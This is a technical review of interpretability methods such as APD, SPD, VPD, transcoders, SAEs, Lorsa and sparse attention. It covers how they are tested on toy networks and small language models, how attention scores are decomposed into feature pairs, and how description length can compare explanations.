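The simplest model is the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with five features in two dimensions or 40 in ten. If only feature 3 is active, the other columns of W multiply zeros when W is applied, and the ReLU removes most of what they add when Wᵀ is applied. So the natural mechanisms are the columns of W, each written as a rank-one matrix the size of W with zeros in the other columns. A singular value decomposition of W could not find all five mechanisms in the smaller model, because a 2 × 5 matrix has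 rank at most 2.

To score a decomposition, the researchers compare each column of W with the matching column of every component and pick the component with the highest cosine similarity. One score is the average of these similarities, and the other is the average ratio of the two columns' lengths. Perfect recovery gives 1 on both.

The harder version multiplies the compressed vector by an identity matrix I before decoding it. A transcoder trained on that step could keep splitting its features as its dictionary grew. But in the two-dimensional case, I is a 2 × 2 matrix, which is the sum of two rank-one pieces. The correct decomposition for five features therefore has seven pieces, five for W and two for I.

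| Model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components pointed in the right directions but were up to 11% too short, probably because one of its penalties shrinks them. It was also brittle on the smallest model, where it needed a change to its attributions that did not help elsewhere. SPD gave the same result from different random starts and needed less tuning than APD.

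A decomposition with a single component equal to the whole of W would also get 1 on both of these scores, so the number and contents of the components matter too. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the five-feature model and used five, one per column, leaving the rest near zero. None of its rank-one subcomponents could have equaled W on its own, because the columns of a rank-one matrix are all parallel and the five columns of W point in five different directions.

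The correct decomposition of the identity model does not have the sparsest graph. Each column of W generally overlaps with both pieces of I, so there can be up to ten connections into the identity step and ten out of it. A transcoder with five features could have only five in and five out, apart from interference. So even in a network this small, a decomposition that follows the weights can have more connections than one that follows the features.

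### More functions than neurons

The next model takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with few of them active at a time, and has to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each one. A fixed random matrix spreads the inputs over a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP layer of 50 neurons reads the stream and writes back to it, and the transpose of the random matrix reads off the answers. The stream already carries xᵢ, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLUs.

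With one neuron per function, the network would handle 50 functions and ignore the other 50. The trained network did better than that by spreading each function over several neurons. Braun and colleagues called this *compressed computation*. (The AND network described earlier, from a paper with a similar title, is a different model.)

APD started with 130 components for the 100 functions because some components stop activating during training. It learned components that each handled one function, though some also partly computed a second. Removing half of the components barely changed the output as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed, but removing those raised the error a lot.

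SPD split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and each used almost the same neurons as the original network uses for that function. For the output weight matrix, APD had found roughly one piece per function, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, in effect a single piece of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know beforehand which answer was right. They now think a badly chosen k made APD's answer wrong.

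They are probably right. The 100 functions produce 100 patterns of activity across 50 neurons, so the patterns cannot all be independent. A piece that reads one function's pattern will therefore respond to others, and no ReLU follows to remove the errors. Still, this part of the test had no agreed answer in advance, and the method being tested helped to determine that answer.

SPD's decomposition also depends on the strength of its penalty on causal importance. If the penalty is too strong, the importances fall well below 1 and the output matrix splits into about one subcomponent per function, much like in APD's decomposition. The reconstruction error also rises, which a researcher could notice without knowing the mechanism. If the penalty is too weak, one input activates many subcomponents of the input matrix. This is harder to notice in a language model, where nobody knows how many should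 be active, but a researcher could raise the penalty until the reconstruction error starts to rise.

### Whether the network does what its designers intended

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) give a different account of what the network is doing in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The 100 random directions in the residual stream overlap slightly, so each output receives xᵢ plus a little of every other active input. To match the correct answers, the neurons have to cancel these extra contributions as well as compute the ReLUs.

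The mixture is large enough to matter. When one input is active and equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, the overlaps add an average squared error of about 0.033, summed over the outputs, compared with 0.167 for leaving out that input's ReLU. Reducing the error from the overlaps for many inputs could lower the loss without computing any more ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues separated the two parts of the training objective and found that the network's advantage over one that computes only 50 ReLUs grew with the size of the mixing term and vanished without it. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace linked to the mixing matrix's largest eigenvalues. A solution calculated from the mixing matrix alone had a similar pattern of losses, though it did not match the trained network.

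This is strong evidence that the network does not perform the kind of computation in superposition that Hänni and colleagues describe. Braun and colleagues suspected a difference and so chose a separate name, but they could not settle the question. SPD's pieces still match the trained weights, because that comparison used the network's own neurons. But each piece may mostly be cancelling the mixture, which casts doubt on the description of it as computing one ReLU.

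### Mechanisms spread over layers

Another model has the same task but splits the 50 neurons between two MLP layers, so each function uses neurons in both. APD again found components for individual functions, but more of them handled two functions instead of one. APD struggled with models of more than two layers. SPD also worked on a version with three layers, 51 neurons and 102 functions. SPD's results varied with the random start, and in the two-layer model its pieces were slightly too strong for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand. The objection about mixing should apply here too, because these models use the same task and the same kind of random matrix.

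Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the subcomponent for function 7 in one layer with its counterpart in the next. This is easy when both respond to the same known input, but in a language model an algorithm has to find the groups.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for mechanisms in gradients. For each input, they compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output. They then look for a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a weighted sum of a few of them reproduces the gradient for any input.

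For a single layer y = Wx, the gradient is nonzero only in the columns of W whose inputs are on. An input with one active feature therefore picks out one column, which is the kind of answer expected for the superposition model. But a gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a weight that would matter under a larger change, as with the AND neuron whose derivatives were zero. The method also reconstructs gradients instead of weights, so its directions need not add up to the original network.

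### Copying a token with two attention heads

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to attention. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contains a special token s at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first s. For example, the correct prediction after "k b s q f s" is q.

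The expected solution has two steps. At q, the first head attends to the previous token and records that q follows an s. At the final s, the second head attends to a token with that record and copies its identity. This arrangement is called an *induction head*.

SPD found one subcomponent in each of the first head's query, key and value matrices, and one in each of the second head's query and key matrices. The second head's value matrix had 11 subcomponents, about five of which were active at q. A rank-one matrix passes on only a single number, which makes it hard to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

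The decomposed model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but the KL divergence between their attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. This difference is probably harmless, because the first head's query subcomponent is active almost only at q. Without it, the head spreads its attention evenly over the other tokens, which does not affect the answer. But the decomposition would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the original head attends at positions where the subcomponent is inactive. Christensen and Smith say that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in toy transformers, and that their own evidence comes largely from ablations.

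### Unrelated circuits that merge

VPD includes a frequency penalty because unrelated mechanisms can share one rank-one subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical network that has 64 rank-one circuits packed into layers only 21 neurons wide, with exactly one circuit running on any input.

The forum post *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes the trick behind this packing. Some neurons form blocks, and each input includes labels for a pair of blocks. The data starts in the first block of the pair. In the next layer, a huge negative bias switches off every block except the second, so the data moves there, and the layer after that sends it back to the first. The designer can choose the weights between any two blocks freely, so each pair can hold its own circuit. Eight starting blocks and eight destination blocks give 64 pairs.

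If each block is a single neuron, the eight circuits that start from neuron 1 use eight weights, all in one column of the weight matrix. A matrix with only one nonzero column has rank one, so all eight circuits fit into one subcomponent even though they are unrelated.

Every input needs exactly one subcomponent whether there are 64 separate ones or eight merged ones, so only the frequency penalty favors splitting the merged ones.

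Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of merging in real decompositions, where some subcomponents had two unrelated roles, depending on whether their reading was strongly positive or strongly negative. Running VPD on the ping-pong network would be an easy way to check whether the frequency penalty is strong enough in practice, because all 64 circuits are known.

### Known units in a small language model

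All of these networks do artificial tasks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) wanted known units in a model that processes ordinary language, so they trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active may fire on each token. Each MLP output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known directions, the form an SAE assumes.

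The neurons also seem to have clear meanings. On an automated test like the one for JSAE features, they scored 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third MLP layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons, and compared the learned output directions with the true ones. They used five versions of the rule that limits how many features are active, including *BatchTopK*, which applies the limit across a batch instead of to each token, and *Matryoshka*, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

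| Rule | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The similarity is the average cosine between each true direction and its closest learned one. The transcoder did better on both measures with every rule, and the gaps were far larger than the variation between random starts. The SAE scored poorly even though its assumptions hold exactly here. Like the SAEs that Plascencia trained on artificial data, it reconstructed its input fairly well from the wrong units.

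The transcoder's own result is not very good either. Its cosine of 0.72 is an angle of about 44 degrees, although 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score only about 0.24. The comparison also somewhat favors the transcoder, because this layer has the same form as one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder still scored best when its rule differed from the layer's, but all five rules belong to the same family. They also compared only units in one layer of one model, so the result does not show whether the transcoder's connections match the true ones.

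They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. The dense layer therefore has polysemantic neurons and a likely set of underlying features, so researchers could run SAEs, transcoders and VPD on it and see which recovers the sparse neurons. However, the imitation is imperfect, and the dense layer may organise the computation differently.

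### From toy models to language models

SPD passed nearly every toy test, but Bushnaq and colleagues had to change it before they were satisfied with its decomposition of a language model. Training with random masks alone left decompositions that a deliberate search could break, a weakness the toy tests had not exposed. A method can recover a few dozen well-separated mechanisms and still fail when thousands overlap and cancel.

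The toy models also did not reveal a problem with how SPD decides which subcomponents matter. In those models, a tiny network for each subcomponent could predict its importance from that subcomponent's activation alone. Christensen and Smith point out that this fails on text such as "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the two occurrences of "bank" activate a subcomponent equally, it gets the same importance for both, although the second occurrence matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network to supply the context, and VPD uses a much larger network for the same purpose.

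Failures on toy models are more informative than passes. A method that cannot separate two rank-one pieces of a 2 × 2 matrix is unlikely to do better on a language model. APD had trouble with the identity matrix and with three layers, in networks small enough to inspect completely. These failures exposed specific faults, such as the need to choose k in advance.

Christensen and Smith also tried SPD on GPT-2 Small, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. With so little text, most of the model's weights are unneeded, and the decomposition can use them to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time during training. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them in the original model sharply lowered the probability of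 the right sport for the matching athlete, so those subcomponents affect the answer. But without a known circuit to compare against, they could not check whether the other subcomponents were right or whether any were missing.

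## Sparse connections in attention layers

Researchers designed transcoders and Jacobian SAEs for MLP layers. These layers process one token at a time, so every connection joins two features at the same position. An attention layer connects features at different positions and computes the strength of those connections from the input text.

### Two circuits in each head

The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues splits an attention head into two parts. The *query-key (QK) circuit* sets how much each token attends to the others. If x_t is the residual stream at token t and x_s is the stream at token s (either t itself or an earlier token), the head computes, up to a constant scaling factor,

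score(t, s) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s

where W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices. A *softmax* then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

attention(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σᵤ exp(score(t, u))

where the sum runs over t and all earlier tokens. The *output-value (OV) circuit* sets what the head copies, using the product W_OV of the output and value matrices:

output(t) = Σₛ attention(t, s) · W_OV x_s

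Now suppose a dictionary rewrites each stream as a sum of features, where feature i has strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ. The score becomes

score(t, s) = Σ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

summed over every pair of a feature i at token t and a feature j at token s. The OV circuit connects features at s to features at t, but these pairs set how strong the connections are. A complete graph would therefore need edges that act on other edges.

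For example, suppose the text is "Aunt Sally", and the head at "Sally" can attend to either token. "Sally" activates a "first name" feature at strength 2, and "Aunt" activates a "title" feature at strength 2. The QK weight between these two features is 1, and all other QK weights are 0. The score is then 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for "Aunt" and 0 for "Sally", so the head gives "Aunt" e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) of its attention, or 98%.

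"Aunt" also activates a feature for the word itself, again at strength 2. The OV circuit maps this feature to "the previous token was Aunt" with a weight of 1, so the head adds 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 to that second feature. If the "title" feature were off, both scores would be 0, and the head would divide its attention evenly and add only 1. The "title" feature therefore nearly doubles the strength of the connection between the other two features.

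Other tokens also affect this connection. If a third token had a score of 4 too, the share for "Aunt" would fall to about 50%, even though nothing had changed at either end of the connection.

An attention graph can be sparse over positions (each token attends to few others), over heads (few heads carry a given connection) or over feature pairs (few pairs account for a score). Without such sparsity, the number of possible connections is very large. In a 100-token text with 32 active features per token, an MLP layer has about 100,000 pairs of active input and output features, while the scores of a single attention head involve about 5 million pairs.

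### What frozen patterns leave out

The usual way to avoid this problem is to hold the attention pattern fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same, and notes that the direct effects are then exact for that input but leave out the features' influence on the attention patterns. In the example, the frozen graph has an edge of 1.96 from the "Aunt" feature and no edges from "title" or "first name".

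Taking derivatives through the softmax would not fix this, for the same reason as with the earlier head whose scores were 10 and 0. The "title" feature's estimated contribution would be only about 0.14, although removing the feature lowers the output by 0.96.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that, for many prompts, the frozen graph is useless without an explanation of why the model attended where it did. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The frozen graph showed a direct edge from the letter B in the question to the answer "B", but it didn't show what a researcher wants to know, which is why the model attended to B instead of A or C.

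A frozen graph also sums the contributions of all the heads that carry an edge, and these are hard to separate when the two features the edge connects are several layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or skip the layer, giving 13 options per layer and about 370,000 routes across five layers, not counting the choice of intermediate tokens.

A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes *multitoken transcoders*, in which each feature has its own learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The mixture shows which heads carry the feature, but the patterns still come from the original model, and the method doesn't explain how the model computed them.

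### Tracing a score to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain the patterns by working with the scores, before the softmax. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, expand each score into a sum over feature pairs as above (plus terms for the SAE's bias and error), and list the terms by size. To show what the attention was for, they also split each edge of the graph between the heads. Head h's share of the edge from feature j at token s to feature i at token t is

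attention_h(t, s) · zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_OV dⱼ)

using that head's own W_OV. Having an SAE at every layer means that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row, which removes the problem of counting routes. The cost is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand.

One of their prompts mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has two steps. At the first "Sally", a set of heads copies information from "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side interacts with a feature for titles on the key side. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" through features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the key side of the important heads, the model stopped copying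 and predicted generic aunt names. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads make up for earlier ones that stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

The method is most useful when the OV circuit reads much the same features on two prompts with different answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the relevant features receive strong input from fairly generic features on "banana", so a frozen graph would do little to explain the difference. The prompts differ in which heads carry this input. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of one group of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lowers those of another, the discordance heads. The pair "red" and "banana" does the reverse.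 On the yellow prompt, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No".

It is less clear how sparse the scores are over feature pairs. When the aunt is called Mary Sue, at least two independent kinds of pair contribute: "Mary" with "token after Mary", and aunt-or-uncle names with each other. Kamath and colleagues say that even this account is a dramatic oversimplification. Their case studies show that the largest pairs can be meaningful and can control the output, but nothing in the method encourages the number of pairs to be small.

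The softmax also remains unexplained. A head may attend to one token because the scores of the others are low, and researchers have to look for such inhibition by hand. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to options based on a "correct answer" feature, but the graph showed little of how the model computed that feature, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

Other researchers have tried to make the pairs simpler. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that trained SAEs with a learnable mask on the feature pairs and a penalty on the mask, much as Drori did for transcoders. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into interpretable low-rank parts, and a high score arises when the query and the key line up within one of them. *Extracting Rule-based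 Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head's computation with weighted rules, in which feature a followed later by feature b makes some output feature more or less likely. These rules apply to any text, whereas the lists of Kamath and colleagues describe one pair of tokens in one prompt.

### Thousands of small heads

Explaining each head's scores separately may be the wrong approach if a behaviour is spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that behaviours are often spread this way, and call this *attention superposition*. They replace the whole attention layer with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which they train to reproduce the original layer's output from its input, as a transcoder does for an MLP.

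Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction. Its activation at token t is a single number,

z(t) = Σₛ attention(t, s) · (w · x_s)

where w is the direction it reads. The layer keeps only the heads with the largest activations at each token.

| Model | Original heads | Lorsa heads | Active Lorsa heads per token | Separate QK circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
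| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

A Lorsa layer has more active heads than the original layer, but each head writes far fewer numbers. The 32 heads in an ordinary Llama layer each write 128 numbers per token, or 4,096 in total, while the whole Lorsa layer writes 128. The Lorsa layer also has 512 million parameters, eight times the original's 64 million.

Some Lorsa heads are clearer versions of known heads. In Pythia, one copies "you" when the current token has appeared earlier with "you" after it, a function that two of the original heads share almost evenly. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads in this way. For "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt: one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that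 fits all three. On an automated test of interpretability, Lorsa heads scored significantly better than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

Lorsa is therefore sparse over heads, but any number of feature pairs can contribute to an attention score. He et al. wanted each head to have its own small QK circuit, but reconstruction became much worse when they shrank the circuits. They kept the circuits at the original size instead, with each group of 64 or 128 heads sharing one. A head's z(t) shows which tokens it read from, but a researcher would still need something like the method of Kamath et al. to find out why.

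Most Lorsa heads also never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the space available to them. Starting each group of Lorsa heads with one original head's query and key weights, and within the directions that head uses, sharply reduced the dead parameters and improved reconstruction. This may also make the groups more likely to stay close to the original heads, which is a drawback if the aim is to find units that span several of them.

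A readable graph also needs simple connections between Lorsa heads. In 2025, He and colleagues reported that they had looked for Lorsa heads that feed the queries or keys of later ones but found none. In a later version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report clean circuits in a toy transformer in which they made every layer sparse, and they call this work an early attempt.

### Removing connections between tokens

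A head that attends to only a few tokens leaves fewer patterns to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues train existing models further to get this result, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a method from December 2025. They add a gate to every connection between a pair of tokens:

gate(t, s) = 1 with probability σ(q_t · k_s), and 0 otherwise

Here q_t and k_s are the head's query and key vectors, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention share, so a closed gate blocks the connection completely, which a softmax alone cannot do. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a set target. The penalty on open gates rises when the loss is under the target and falls when it is over.

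GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 with 0.22% of its connections still open. For a 64-token text, that is roughly five open connections per head across the whole text, so a given head copies nothing at most tokens. The loss of OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 with 0.44% of its connections open.

They also trained small transformers to add two-digit numbers. With ordinary attention, information about each digit spread over all the tokens. With the gates, the first layer attended to the digits to be added, and the second attended to the carry only when there was one.

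On standard circuit tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The larger reduction in connections is expected, because the penalty counts connections between tokens and ignores heads. To account for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph, the sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads.

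Each open gate still has to be explained in terms of its query and key, but so few are open that a researcher can examine them individually. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues traced the queries of those five heads mostly to features for bracketed tokens, and the keys to features for "opposite" and "large". They say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' results on Haiku, but in Haiku the "opposite" features that mattered were on the query side. The models and prompts differ, so both results could be right.

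The main objection, which applies to every retrained network, is that these five heads explain the sparse model but may explain little about the original model.

### Single channels

A weight-sparse transformer can have simple attention scores because few weights feed each query and key. Each score is a sum of query-key products, one per channel in the head. The string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues has a head that is about as sparse over feature pairs as possible. A single key channel detects the opening quotation mark and the matching query channel is nearly constant, so one product explains the score.

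However, sparse weights don't make attention sparse over positions. The bracket-counting circuit in the same model has a head with few connections that averages over every token so far, so by the end of a 200-token text it reads from 200 positions. A penalty on connections between tokens would discourage this mechanism even though it is simple to describe.

### Subcomponents that span several heads

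VPD, the parameter decomposition method, needs no special treatment for attention. It splits the query and key matrices into rank-one subcomponents, which makes every score a sum over pairs of them. For query subcomponent c and key subcomponent c′, the pair contributes

(V_c · x_t) × (U_cᵀ R U_c′) × (V_c′ · x_s)

where the V's are read directions, the U's are the parts of the write directions that belong to this head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Many recent models use such a rotation to represent position. Because of it, the same pair of subcomponents can raise the score of a token one step back and lower the score of a token further away.

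A subcomponent's write direction covers all the heads in its layer. In the second layer of their four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key subcomponents have nonzero weights in every head. This alone is weak evidence that the subcomponents act across heads, because small weights might have no effect. They therefore looked for a behaviour that several heads share.

The behaviour studied was attention to the previous token. One head in this layer gives that token about 60% of its attention, and other heads do so less strongly. In several heads, the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while deleting any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable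 effect. Removing only this pair's contribution to the attention scores also destroyed the behaviour.

A single pair of query and key subcomponents explains behavior spread across several heads, so the explanation is sparse over feature pairs but not over heads or tokens. The model needs the query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. These subcomponents hardly respond to the content of the text and mostly supply information about distance, which a researcher could describe once and then treat as background.

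The same query subcomponent also works with a more selective key subcomponent, which the model needs on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text, and different heads attend to it at different distances. A third behaviour pairs a query subcomponent for some uses of verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key subcomponent for "it". Both the query and the key depend on the words in this case, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that the vast majority of attention scores in the layer involve at least one of the two subcomponents that are almost always active.

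When the heads attend to the previous token, their OV circuits read from directions that overlap about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less. This suggests that the heads attend to the same token but pick up different information from it, though the effects were weak. An account of the behaviour therefore needs one pair of subcomponents for the attention pattern and many more for the information the heads move. The layer has 226 live value subcomponents and 97 live output subcomponents, compared with 15 for queries and 48 for keys.

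With those numbers, the layer has only 720 query-key pairs, few enough to delete in order of size while measuring how much the predictions worsen. The other three layers might have more pairs, because this one has the fewest live subcomponents.

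## Description length as a common yardstick

Researchers need a common measure to trade off having fewer active units, fewer connections and fewer heads, and bits could provide one. The idea is to treat an explanation as a message to somebody who wants to reconstruct what the network does. Its *description length* is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, plus the number needed to state the network's behaviour given the explanation.

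Statisticians use a similar rule to choose between models, the principle of *minimum description length*. In the standard form, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets out, the best model H of some data x is the one that minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

The first term is the length of the model. The second is the length of the data when encoded for a recipient who already has the model, and it is short if the model assigns the data high probability. A complicated model is worth stating only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own length.

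In an explanation of a network, the dictionary and the connections belong to the first term, because the recipient needs them only once. The list of active features belongs to the second term, because it changes with every token. Sparse connections therefore reduce the first term, and sparse activity reduces the second.

### Working the sums

Suppose a dictionary has 32,000 features and 32 are active on a token. Identifying one feature takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so identifying all 32 separately takes about 480 bits. But their order doesn't matter, and 32 features can be listed in about 2¹¹⁸ different orders, so a code that ignores order needs only about 360 bits. Storing each feature's strength in 7 bits adds another 224.

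If a weight matrix has a million possible connections and only 1,000 of them exist, which is the density of the sparsest OpenAI models, identifying those 1,000 takes about 11,400 bits by the same calculation. Storing an 8-bit value for each adds 8,000 bits. After 32 tokens, naming the active features has taken more bits than identifying which connections exist.

Which kind of sparsity is worth more therefore depends on how much text there is to explain. Compare two equally accurate explanations. The first has 1,000 connections and 32 active features per token. The second has 2,000 connections and 31 active features. Leaving out the values, the totals are:

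| Tokens to explain | 1,000 connections, 32 active | 2,000 connections, 31 active |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22,200 bits | 31,300 bits |
| 940 | 351,000 bits | 351,000 bits |
| 1 million | 361 million bits | 351 million bits |

On a short prompt, the explanation with fewer connections is much shorter, but beyond about 940 tokens, the one with fewer active features is shorter. Over a billion tokens, having one fewer active feature per token saves 10 billion bits, more than a thousand times the number needed to state all million weights. So a researcher who minimises description length over a large amount of text has almost no reason to want sparse connections.

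One reply is that connections can save bits on every token too. If the recipient can calculate a later layer's features from an earlier layer's, the message can leave the later ones out. With 32,000 features in each layer and ten inputs to each later feature, the connections take about 6.7 million bits to state. If they predict the later features exactly, they save that many bits after about 11,500 tokens. However, a fully dense graph might predict slightly better than a sparse one. Stating its billion weights would take about 8 billion bits, or 8 bits per token over a billion tokens. If the dense graph saved more than that in corrections, it would still be the shorter explanation.

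### Choosing a dictionary by its length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) use description length to choose between SAEs. They fix an acceptable error, train a range of SAEs that meet it, and round the feature strengths as coarsely as the error allows. Then they pick the SAE whose active features take the fewest bits to describe. They leave out the decoder's description length because it doesn't grow with the amount of data.

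For GPT-2, they compare three ways of stating one activation vector:

- An SAE with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active, takes 1,405 bits.
- The 768 raw activations take 5,376 bits.
- A dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text takes 13,993 bits.

The last figure seems to be a mistake. The paper's formula adds the 7 bits for the strength to about 2,000 bits for the name, which gives roughly 2,000. Multiplying them instead gives 13,993. The SAE has the shortest description either way.

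Leaving the decoder out of the description length is safe only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. Otherwise, a useless SAE with a separate entry for every activation vector would score best, since naming one entry out of a billion takes only 30 bits. Counting the dictionary rules this out, because each new token would also need a new entry of about 5,000 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the method on images of handwritten digits. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that could appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but the dataset is very simple.

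The method can also decide when to split a feature. Reporting whether a feature is on takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per token, where p is the fraction of tokens on which it is on. Suppose A and B are each on 10% of the time, independently. Reporting them takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.94 bits. An SAE could instead learn "A only", "B only" and "both", which lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the length to 0.95 bits. If A and B occur together 9% of the time, the split version takes only 0.60 bits and is worth having. An SAE trained purely for sparsity would split in both cases.

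By the same formula, a unit that is almost always on takes few bits to report. VPD's query subcomponent that the model needs on 96.7% of tokens takes about 0.2 bits per token. But the calculation doesn't count connections. Any later unit that uses A now needs one connection from "A only" and another from "both", which is how a latent like Drori's ends up with 169 inputs.

### Bits in parameter decomposition

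Braun and colleagues derived the penalties in APD from the same principle. If there are C components, an explanation of one input has to name each active component, at log₂ C bits, and give α bits for each rank-one matrix inside it:

length = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

where the sum runs over the active components. The first part is the reason to want few active components, and the second is the reason to want simple ones. The setting α controls the resolution. At 0, the shortest answer is a single component equal to the whole network, and when α is very large, every component has rank one.

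Bushnaq and colleagues use almost the same sum to group VPD's subcomponents into larger components that can span several matrices. Suppose there are 10,000 components, α is 8, and the model needs each of two rank-one subcomponents on 1,000 tokens. Described separately, they take 2,000 × (13.3 + 8), or about 42,600 bits. A merged component takes 13.3 + 16 bits on each token where the model needs either subcomponent. Merging therefore gives a shorter description if the model needs both together on more than about 550 of the 1,000 tokens.

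Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two parts of the sum by imagining two recipients. One receives explanations of a whole dataset and gets the dictionary first, so a name is enough to identify each subcomponent. The other receives an explanation of a single input and has no dictionary, so the message has to include the matrices. A name takes about 13 bits, while a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, or about 31,000 bits at 8 bits each. The value of α determines how much the second recipient counts, and they did not tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually readable. The grouping is also based only on which subcomponents the model needs on the same token, so it could miss the link between the query and key of an induction head.

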